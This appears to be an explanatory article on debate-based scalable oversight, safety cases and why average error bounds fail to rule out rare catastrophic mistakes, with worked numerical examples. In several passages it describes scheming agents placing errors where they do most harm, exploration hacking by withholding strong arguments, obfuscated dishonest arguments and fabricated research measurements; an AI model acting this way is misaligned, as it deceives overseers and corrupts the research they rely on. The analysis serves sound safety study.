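# Average error bounds and rare catastrophic mistakes in AI oversight arguments

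## How an oversight game becomes an argument that a system is safe

An average error bound is an upper limit on the share of an AI system's answers or actions that are wrong, averaged over the questions it is likely to be given. Some researchers hope to prove such limits from the way a system was trained, and to use them in an argument that the system is safe to use. But a limit of one error in a thousand can hold whether the errors fall on trivial steps or on the few steps where a mistake would be disastrous. A developer who relies on the limit must therefore also show something about the setting in which the system will work. The argument starts from a training game and ends with a claim about a deployed system, and its details determine how much more the developer has to show.

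### Safety cases

Engineers call an argument of this kind a safety case. The usual definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other fields, including healthcare and high-rise building, have since adopted them.

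*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components, which are the argument, the evidence, the objective and the scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", so a developer cannot meet it by reporting that the tests were state of the art. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. A sound case for an agent confined to an isolated datacentre does not show that the same agent is safe with internet access.

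AI companies have begun to write that they should eventually produce safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training the most capable models by reward) continues, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". But Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

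Feakins and fellow assurance researchers object that alignment researchers tend to argue for safety only at the point of deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are one step among many. An argument from training partly answers this objection, since its main evidence concerns how the system came to behave as it does.

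### Scalable oversight and debate

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by rewarding outputs that a judge approves. When the work is too long or too difficult for the judge to assess, the reward goes to whatever looks right. Scalable oversight refers to methods for giving correct feedback on work that people cannot judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two older definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of scarce human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

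Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is one such method. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge's verdict sets their rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with code review. Suppose a company wants to train a system to write large, complicated software changes. The company has one AI system write each change and a second look for flaws in it, instead of having an expert read the change in full. The reviewer claims that a particular function gives the wrong value on a certain input. The coder responds by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does something else. The coder points to the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in production differs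 from the documented one. A human judge can now settle the dispute by checking which version is in production, without understanding the rest of the code.

The exchange follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. One path should be enough because a coder who expects the reviewer to attack the weakest step gains little by hiding a bug, since the debate will tend to end up at the bug. This reasoning assumes that the reviewer can find the weak step. Sometimes both debaters know an argument has a flaw but neither can locate it, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. To cope with this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate in which one player assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims.

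The designers of such a game want a guarantee about where training ends up. As the two players improve, they may reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy. Real training will at best come close, so the relevant notion is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can raise its expected reward by more than a small amount α. Training questions come from a probability distribution μ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium of the game, the answering system is right on almost all questions from μ, which is a condition on its average error.

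Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* places this kind of result between testing and full proof. Testing alone cannot cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a model obeys a specification on every input seems very hard to get. A theorem about the equilibrium, together with evidence that training reached it, requires less than a full proof and could give more assurance than testing.

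### The four claims

Pfau works with three colleagues on the most detailed attempt so far to turn debate training into a safety case. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger they want to exclude is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. Theirs is a sketch in the sense that many of its details are hypothetical and some of its evidence does not yet exist. A developer would have to defend four claims:

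1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any approximate global equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, with training still going on, the error rate does not drift past ε, which is somewhat larger than ε′.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this deployment.

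Claim 1 concerns a particular model and its training run. Flattening returns from training are some evidence for it, but a model could also level off because it avoids trying certain high-reward strategies, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees" against this, but say they do not know how to get robust ones.

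Claim 2 rests partly on a theorem about the game and partly on an assumption about people. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary, impractically large procedure that would pursue every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess every branch. If debate reaches nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and the full procedure is mostly right, then the trained system is mostly right too. Random errors by the judges should average out over training, but systematic errors would not, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

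After deployment, a model faces new questions, and one that behaved well only because of its training may stop. Claim 3 therefore relies on continued training. The developers keep using debates to judge every answer and action, and regularly retrain the model on the results, so that the pressure towards correct answers stays the same as before deployment.

Claims 1 to 3 yield a number, ε, and Claim 4 is the step from that number to safety. The debate game offers little help with Claim 4, because that claim depends on how many wrong actions it would take to cause a disaster where the system is deployed. Claim 4 also has to cover every kind of mistake, since the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and ε therefore counts both innocent mistakes and deliberate falsehoods.

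Irving and his three co-authors do not claim that a developer could make this argument today. They conclude that it "is not strong with current techniques", and little has happened since to change that judgement. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that no scalable oversight method now in use can be proved to work at scale, even in a toy mathematical setting. He added that when models reason adversarially back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, whereas human debaters can keep going for hours. Irving thinks that some version of scalable oversight is part of the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

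Even if the first three claims held, a gap would remain at claim 4. A perfect theorem and flawless training would not close it, and neither would better debate protocols of the same general kind.

### A datacentre, and two thousand errors

The deployment that Buhl and colleagues imagine has two parts. In the first, a copy of the system works as an agent in a datacentre with no external connection. Developers send it a research question that would take people about 5 to 15 days to answer, such as what rule a piece of software should use for storing context. The agent runs for a fixed period, say 12 hours, and may use the datacentre's resources however it likes. It produces something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. A "checker" version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time.

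The second part is a copy that answers questions. It helps developers brainstorm and plan research but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. It needs its own safety case because it can affect the world only through what it persuades people to do. The company must also show that the two copies together add no new danger, for example by covertly coordinating. The rest of the discussion focuses on the agent.

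Some invented numbers make the error rate easier to picture. Let the agent take 2,000 actions in each 12-hour run, where an action might be editing a file, launching an experiment or writing down a measurement. Let the company make 1,000 runs a year, some of them in parallel, and let ε be 0.1%. Then:

- each run contains 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 errors on average;
- a year contains 1,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000 actions;
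- the bound allows up to 2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 errors in that year.

The figures depend on what counts as an action, which the sketch leaves open. Dividing the same work into ten times as many actions would give 20 errors per run at the same error rate.

A researcher who got two things wrong in 2,000 steps would be unusually careful by human standards, and most mistakes in a day of experiments, such as a mislabelled axis or a wasted run, do little harm. But one of the two errors might be a fabricated measurement that a whole paper depends on, and the company might then use that paper to decide whether its next model is safe. The central question is therefore which of the 2,000 actions are wrong, and the error rate is the same whichever they are.

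Debate training gives no assurance that the remaining errors are scattered roughly at random, since they are the ones that judges failed to catch. The worst possibility is scheming, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming agent limited to two errors per run would choose errors that advance that objective over trivial ones such as mislabeled axes. The 2025 sketch therefore treats every remaining error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it, and relies on how the system is deployed to keep it safe.

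### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether an oversight game can support an argument that a system is safe depends on whether the deployment is low-stakes or high-stakes, a distinction that Buhl and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A deployment is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can cause unacceptable harm before the developers can retrain the system, and high-stakes otherwise. In a low-stakes deployment, it makes sense to judge the system by its average behaviour, because a few bad actions do little harm and retraining can correct the tendency behind them. In a high-stakes deployment, a system that behaves well on average can still cause a disaster through a few bad decisions.

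Whether the stakes are low or high depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The research agent may be in a low-stakes position while it is confined to its datacentre and people or checkers examine each paper before anyone acts on it. If the same agent, with the same error rate, had permission to change the company's security settings, a single action could cause a catastrophe.

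Important work can be done in a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early systems with roughly human-level general ability might, under careful enough conditions, do essential safety research in such a setting. The research as a whole would be highly consequential, though no individual decision would be. The definition of low stakes also does not guarantee that small harms add up to little over a long deployment, so Christiano's formal version bounds the total loss.

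This distinction is separate from a more familiar one in alignment research, which sorts failures by their cause. A system may go wrong because its training rewarded the wrong thing, so that even perfect pursuit of the reward would give bad results. Researchers call this reward misspecification, and the task of avoiding it outer alignment. The reward may also have been right, but the system learned something that matches it only in familiar situations. This is goal misgeneralisation, the concern of inner alignment. For example, an agent that pads its papers with plausible falsehoods because judges used to reward them was trained on the wrong objective. If it learned to report small experiments honestly but misreports large ones, it has generalised badly. Either fault could lead to a minor mistake or a catastrophic one, depending on what the agent is in a position to do.

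The debate argument depends on a connection between the two distinctions. Debate is a way of getting the objective right, but it does not by itself ensure that a system generalises well. The forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore adds continued training, which it says deals with bad generalisation well enough if the objective is right and the stakes are low. New situations will produce some errors, the debates will penalise those they catch, and the system will adapt before much harm is done. When the stakes are high, retraining comes too late. Claim 4 then fails by definition, and claim 3 also loses its support, because the mistakes from which the system was supposed to learn would do too much harm.

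## What the debate theorems bound

Claim 2 of the safety case, that the trained system's error rate is at most ε′, rests partly on a theorem about the debate game. The earliest debate theorems contain no error rate because they cover each question separately. Researchers introduced an average error rate later, partly to account for debaters of limited ability and partly because debaters learn by training.

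### Perfect debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and showed that the questions two perfect debaters could settle in front of it are those in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes.

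Suppose, for example, that the debate is about how many primes there are below a large number x. One debater, the proposer, gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. The counts for the two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false. The other debater, the challenger, points to the half with the false count. The proposer then splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If x has 300 digits, this takes about 1,000 rounds. An honest proposer always wins, and a dishonest one loses as long as the challenger always knows which half has the false count.

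This guarantee holds for each question and doesn't depend on a probability distribution. But it assumes optimal play, which can take unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and base their hopes for real systems on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hope self-play training can find approximate equilibria and stay near them. Their one experiment measured average accuracy, which rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit.

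In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computation. In their protocols, the honest debater does only a little more work than solving the problem would take, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. The protocols are intended for tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to check every draft in full.

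Doubly-efficient debate also gives a guarantee for each individual question. Whatever the dishonest side does, the judge accepts with probability at least c if the true answer is yes and at most s if it is no, where c is above one half and s is below it. If human judgement always gives the same verdict on the same point, c is 1 and s is 0. If it varies at random, the honest side may lose a debate by chance, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes this arbitrarily rare. These probabilities come from randomness in judging a fixed question.

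The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In the code review example, the coder would have to supply documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. Debate then saves much less work than it was meant to.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debates that follow a single line of argument avoid that drawback, but they can fail on obfuscated arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers discovered this problem at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes and her colleagues fixed several flaws in the rules before they found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong, and the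 dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

Barnes also gives a mathematical example of this difficulty. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. A proposer claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. Suppose the challenger guesses an interval, and the proposer splits it into ten for the next guess. After three guesses, the challenger has a one in 1,000 chance of having chosen the interval that contains a particular factor.

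### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by giving the second debater an easier task. In their protocol it no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. They call it the estimator, and call the debater that answers the question the prover. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question with yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability, and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
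2. The prover declares the estimator's probability too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. The prover gains the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it named the wrong one.
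5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the claim.
6. At the lowest level the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge, and human judgement replaces the drawn answers.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the arguments may be to small errors. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, the first reward is 1/256, and the later rounds are worth up to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The rising stakes protect an honest prover because an estimator that starts with a false probability must either defend it until human judgement exposes it, or switch to the truth sooner and contradict its earlier figure. In both cases, the prover then wins back more than it has lost.

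Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and declares the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, in units of that round's stakes. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten, so the average gain is zero and the obfuscated argument no longer gives the prover an advantage.

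The estimator in this example is right only on average. On any one question, each of the ten subclaims is either true or false, so the estimator's 90% is wrong about all of them, and the prover usually comes out slightly ahead. The estimator breaks even only over many questions. In the general proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that some estimator exists whose probabilities the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, but they measure the prover's ability to tell them apart as an average over questions drawn from μ. A prover may therefore win with false answers on particular questions, as long as lying gives it no advantage on average over the distribution.

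Their main theorem, Theorem 6.1, consists of two bounds on the prover's reward:

- On nearly all questions, an honest prover with suitable arguments can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth, whatever the estimator does.
- Against a good enough estimator, any prover's average reward is at most its accuracy times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is right on every question earns an average reward of about 1/256, or 0.0039, per debate. One that is right on 90% of questions can earn up to 0.0035, so correcting the other 10% may raise its average reward by as little as 0.0004.

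The proof's bound on the estimator's compute grows with 1/η² and 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. The second factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

### Stability

An estimator could try to defeat a true claim by lowering many probabilities slightly, so that none looks unreasonable. To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to small errors in their subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every value of e, its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, however the errors are correlated.

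For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 600 out of 900 did. To remove the majority, 150 of the 600, or one in four, would have to be wrong, so this argument is stable with ρ = 4. A proof with ten necessary steps is more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong each time, chosen at random, then any given step is wrong 10% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 10.

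The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. It used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the definition above, which is based on the chance that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and joined the paper as authors.

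Stability limits how useful the protocol is, but the bound on dishonest provers does not depend on it. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument whether it is true or false, so some correct answers will fail because they lack a stable argument. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving these to proof-checking software and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

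### What Theorem 6.2 requires

The result closest to claim 2 of the safety case is Theorem 6.2, which turns the two bounds on reward into a bound on accuracy. It has three main premises, all governed by a parameter θ:

- On all but a share θ/ρ^(d+1) of questions, the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that its argument raises (provability).
- On all but the same share, the argument is ρ-stable.
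- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium with α below θ/ρ^(d+1). The equilibrium is of the Stackelberg type, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best reply. In practice, this means updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

If A(x) is the prover's answer to question x and L(x) is the correct one, the conclusion is

P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5θ, for x drawn from μ.

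In words, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5θ of questions correctly, with each question weighted by how often it comes up. The table gives figures for ρ = 4 and d = 3, so ρ^(d+1) = 256.

| | Accuracy above 95% | Accuracy above 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Provability and stability must each hold on | 99.996% of questions | 99.99992% of questions |
| Exceptions to each | fewer than 1 in 25,600 | fewer than 1 in 1,280,000 |
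| α must be below | 0.00004 | 0.0000008 |
| Bound on the estimator's computing needs | 1 unit | 2,500 units |

The premises are much stricter than the conclusion because of how the rewards grow. A correct answer earns 1/256, but an honest prover might lose a full unit of reward on a question where provability or stability fails, which could cancel what it earns on 256 others. The premises become stricter as depth increases. At a depth of 5, ρ^(d+1) is 4,096, which makes them another 16 times stricter.

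The research agent's error rate of 0.1% corresponds to the right-hand column. If its 2,000,000 actions a year were questions from μ, the theorem would require that provability and stability each fail on no more than one or two of them, and it would still allow up to 2,000 errors. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them might still be accurate, but the developer would need other evidence of that.

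### From single questions back to an average

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average-case analysis is not necessary for stable problems, by describing a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who studied the same class of problems, had written in July 2026 that they believed such an analysis was necessary. Four of those researchers helped produce the new result by October.

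In this protocol, the proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues on a subclaim that the challenger picks at random, giving more weight to those that matter more for the conclusion. Because the pick is random, the challenger does not need to know where the flaw is. Suppose a proposer falsely claims that 600 of 900 studies support a drug and that this makes a majority. At least 150 of the 600 must be misreported, so a random pick from the 600 has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one. If the proposer claims only 50 of 99, a single misreported study could make the conclusion false, and the chance of picking it would be 1/50. The protocol rejects such narrow majorities for this reason.

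The challenger catches a wrong answer over d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever the proposer does. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64, and about 300 repetitions raise the probability to 99%. An honest proposer never loses if it has a stable argument that it can fully answer. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers.

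A guarantee for every question might seem to solve the problem of averages, but it concerns the game, and a developer who relies on training needs to know what the trained system will do. Let S be the set of questions that the trained system answers wrongly, and μ(S) the share of questions that fall in it. Suppose each wrong answer costs the system at least g in expected reward, compared with answering correctly. If the system corrected all its answers in S and changed nothing else, its average reward would rise by at least g × μ(S). At an approximate equilibrium, no change of strategy can raise it by more than α. So g × μ(S) ≤ α, and therefore

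μ(S) ≤ α/g.

With α = 0.00004 and g = 1/256, as in prover-estimator debate, α/g is about 1%. The system could be wrong on any 1% of questions and still count as trained to equilibrium. (If its opponent also falls short of its best play by α, the figure doubles. This is one reason why Theorem 6.2 has 5θ in its conclusion.)

A better protocol increases g, which shrinks the share. If the protocol of Li and colleagues rewards a win with 1 and a loss with 0, g is 1/64 and the share falls to about 0.26%. With 300 repetitions, g is almost 1 and the share is about 0.004%, or 80 of the research agent's 2,000,000 actions. Doubly-efficient debate with a perfectly consistent judge gives about the same share. On this reward scale, g cannot exceed 1, so no protocol can bring the bound on μ(S) below α.

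The inequality limits the size of S but not which questions belong to it. To rule out an error on one particular action among 2,000,000 equally likely ones, with g = 1/256, training would have to bring α below two billionths. A developer could raise g on the questions that matter most by rewarding correct answers to them more heavily, but would have to recognise those questions in advance.

Developers can keep the stronger guarantee by running the debates on every answer in use instead of trusting what the system learned. Irving and colleagues expected that developers could skip this step, since a trained system can give its answer without a debate. For the research agent, 300 debates on each of 2,000 actions would mean 600,000 debates in a 12-hour run, each ending in a human judgement. In practice a model would have to predict most of these judgements, and since that model would also be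 trained, its predictions would have their own average error rate.

### Whether training gets there

These calculations take α as given, but nobody knows how to establish it for a large model. Theorem 6.1 proves only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by gradient descent, a standard method of step-by-step improvement, but each step needs the true answers to all the subclaims, so no developer could carry it out. Resolution, a research non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, notes that proofs of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Its founders call debate "useless" in their launch post if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

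Exploration hacking is the most worrying way training could fall short, because it can look like success. α measures the gap between the system's reward and the best reward it could get, but developers see only the rewards of strategies the system has tried.

Buhl and colleagues list several possible tests for whether a model is passing up reward. Developers could freeze the first debater and keep training the second against it. If the first debater's reward holds up, this is some evidence that it had not been avoiding better strategies. They could also sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward more exploration would find. Either test can reveal a missed strategy, but neither can show that none exists. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model. They still prefer this problem to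 detecting scheming directly, because "the model is passing up reward" is much easier to define than "the model is scheming".

Even the reward a system does get is hard to measure precisely enough. If the reward per debate has a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 6 million debates to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.00004, the largest α the theorem allows for 95% accuracy.

Training can also go wrong when no debater is hiding anything. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. In one example, the proposer faces a single question with two possible answers and can support its answer with either of two arguments. The first argument always leads the judge to the truth, but with the second, the verdict depends entirely on the challenger's reply. A proposer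 that starts by guessing has a one in four chance of combining the wrong answer with the second argument. If the challenger's reply then happens to favour the proposer, the proposer wins, has no reason to change, and gives the wrong answer for ever.

The challenger has no reason to change either if it aims to minimise its worst-case losses, because it could lose every round whatever it does. On average, the pair is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, although the proposer's expected losses are at most 1.5 rounds in total. If the challenger is instead scored against what it could have won, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5. But Lechner and colleagues give another example in which opponents scored this way are wrong in half of all rounds, while two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake.

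These examples are deliberately difficult, and training on real questions may go much better. But they show that honesty being a winning strategy does not guarantee that training will produce honesty. A developer would need that inference to hold before using any of the theorems in claim 2.

### Judges, other questions and severity

The theorems model human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can consult. The correct answer to a question is defined as the one that follows from the oracle's answers. If human judges share a false belief, a system that has learned to agree with them counts as accurate, and its real error rate can be far above 5θ. The harm depends on which questions the human judges get wrong.

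In ordinary online learning, where a system learns from a stream of examples, its error rate can fall to the rate of false feedback. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning from debates can be much more sensitive to false feedback, even when the debaters cooperate. For any number D, there are problems on which a learner with perfect feedback makes at most D mistakes, but on which m misjudged rounds force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to D × m. If D is large, a small rate of misjudged rounds can therefore produce a large rate of mistakes.

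The bound also applies only to the training distribution μ. Suppose one kind of question makes up 0.01% of training and 1% of the questions the agent gets in deployment. The agent could get every such question wrong and still have an error rate well below 0.1% on μ, but these errors alone would give it a 1% error rate in deployment. Continued training is meant to deal with such drift in deployment.

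Finally, μ(S) weights wrong answers only by how often their questions come up, and takes no account of how much harm they do.

### How far practice is from the theory

Irving helped design most of these protocols and is cautious about what they have achieved. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to the problem of obfuscated arguments, and expects it to threaten every method in which models help supervise stronger models, because any of these methods may reward a system for an argument that nobody can refute. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem in theory, but only for questions with stable arguments and only under the premises above.

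Experiments give mixed support for debate. Buhl and colleagues report that it has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. Debate has so far mostly not helped when judges and debaters had the same information, which is closer to the situation of a person judging a more capable system. It has had some use at scale in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model trained using one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism.

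Irving observed that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, which may limit how far the theorems apply in practice. The worked example in this section has a depth of only three, but the debate about prime numbers would need about 1,000 rounds.

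## How a small error rate can hide a catastrophic mistake

To bring harm into the calculation, let s(x) be the severity of a mistake in situation x, and let e(x) be the probability that the system makes one there. The expected harm per action is the average of the two multiplied together:

H = E[s(x) × e(x)], for x drawn from μ.

The error rate ε is the average of e(x) alone. The harm also depends on whether mistakes are more likely where they do more damage:

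H = ε × (average severity) + (covariance of s and e).

If severity and error are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the harm is the error rate times the average severity. The covariance is positive if mistakes are more common on high-stakes actions and negative if they are more common on trivial ones.

H also equals ε times the average severity of the mistakes that occur. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this form, which comes from classical risk analysis, to score AI agents. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

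If no single mistake can do more harm than h, then H is at most εh, no matter which actions are mistakes. For example, if ε is 0.1% and h is 10 units, the research agent's 2,000,000 actions a year can cause at most 20,000 units of harm.

Without a useful cap, the worst case takes a little more work. List all the actions from the costliest to the cheapest, and place errors from the top of the list until they make up a share ε of all actions. No other placement does more harm, because moving an error further down the list can only reduce its cost. The worst case is therefore

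H = ε × (mean severity of the costliest ε share of actions).

Financial risk managers call a mean of this kind conditional value at risk. A bank might use it to describe the average loss on its worst 1% of trading days, whereas an ordinary average would combine those days with all the others.

### Forty critical actions

Suppose 40 of the agent's 2,000,000 actions are critical. One of them might be recording the measurement that the company will use to decide whether to release its next model. A failure on a critical action causes 1,000,000 units of harm, and any other error causes 1 unit. The table compares two ways of distributing the 2,000 errors that the bound allows among the agent's actions.

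| | Errors spread evenly | Errors on the costliest actions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failures per year | 0.04 | 40 |
| Ordinary errors per year | about 2,000 | 1,960 |
| Mean severity of an error | 21 units | about 20,000 units |
| Harm per year | about 42,000 units | about 40 million units |

The error rate is the same in both columns, but the harm differs by a factor of about 950. Even the smaller figure is an average of very different years. If errors are spread evenly, there is about a 4% chance of a critical failure in any one year, and in a year without one the harm is only about 2,000 units.

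A much lower error rate barely changes the worst case. If better training cut ε fifty-fold, to 0.002%, the agent could still make 40 errors a year, and all 40 could be critical. The worst case would fall from 40,001,960 units to 40,000,000. The bound would have to be below one error in 2,000,000 actions to rule out even one critical failure.

With h at 1,000,000 units, the simple cap εh is far higher, at 2 billion units a year, because it counts all 2,000 errors as critical when only 40 can be. A developer can use the tighter figure only if it knows roughly how many critical actions there are. Both calculations also assume that harms simply add up, which they may not if several errors in one run interact.

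Other industries set a separate limit on the failures that matter most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites aerospace design, where engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They treat this figure as a target for the safety argument, since nobody could measure it directly. For the research agent, the equivalent would be a limit on the error rate among the 40 critical actions.

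### Giving critical actions more weight

A developer might hope to get such a limit from the bound it already has, by averaging over a different distribution. Let the new distribution give the 40 critical actions half of all the weight. Under μ they have 40/2,000,000 of the weight, or 0.002%, so the change multiplies their weight by 25,000. The error rate on the new distribution could be larger than the old one by the same factor:

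25,000 × 0.001 = 25.

An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound is useless. It allows the agent to be wrong on every critical action.

If the agent were instead trained afresh on the new distribution and achieved an error rate of 0.1% there, its error rate on critical actions could be at most 0.2%, because those actions carry half the weight. The worst case would then be 0.08 critical failures a year, or 80,000 units, which is 1/500 of the previous worst case.

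However, the developer has to recognise the critical actions beforehand. If it overlooks one of the 40, that action goes into the ordinary half of the distribution. The new bound allows about 4,000 errors a year in that half, so the agent could fail on the overlooked action every time, losing the company 1,000,000 units.

A rough label doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for the research agent, 16,000 of its actions a year would be irreversible. Even if these included all 40 critical actions, and the developer gave the 16,000 half the weight in training, an error rate of 0.2% among the 16,000 would still allow 32 errors, all of which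 could be critical. The worst case would fall only from 40 million units to 32 million.

*CASEL* (2026) proposes a layer of software between an agent and its tools that sets how carefully to check each action before it takes effect. In its example, a search and a transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the agent can easily repeat the search, while the transfer is irreversible. Checking every action that changes something would be too crude, since some changes are easy to undo.

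But the research agent's most dangerous action may be easy to undo. Writing a false measurement into a file is technically no different from writing any other number, and anyone could correct it later. The false measurement becomes critical because of the decision people later base on it, and the agent's software and developers may both be unable to predict that decision.

### Rare situations

The 40-million-unit figure is what the bound allows. An actual system may do much better, depending on why it makes mistakes.

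One possible cause is that critical situations are rare in training. In the debate games described earlier, a correct answer was worth 1/256 of a unit of reward. Correcting errors on all 40 critical actions would raise the agent's average reward by 0.002% of 1/256, or about 0.00000008. That is a tenth of the shortfall α that the prover-estimator theorem permits even for 99.9% accuracy. Training could therefore reach an approximate equilibrium without correcting any of these errors.

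The rarity of critical actions matters less if they require the same skills as common ones. An agent that has learned to copy measurements accurately will probably copy a critical one accurately too. Rarity is more dangerous when critical situations are also unfamiliar or difficult.

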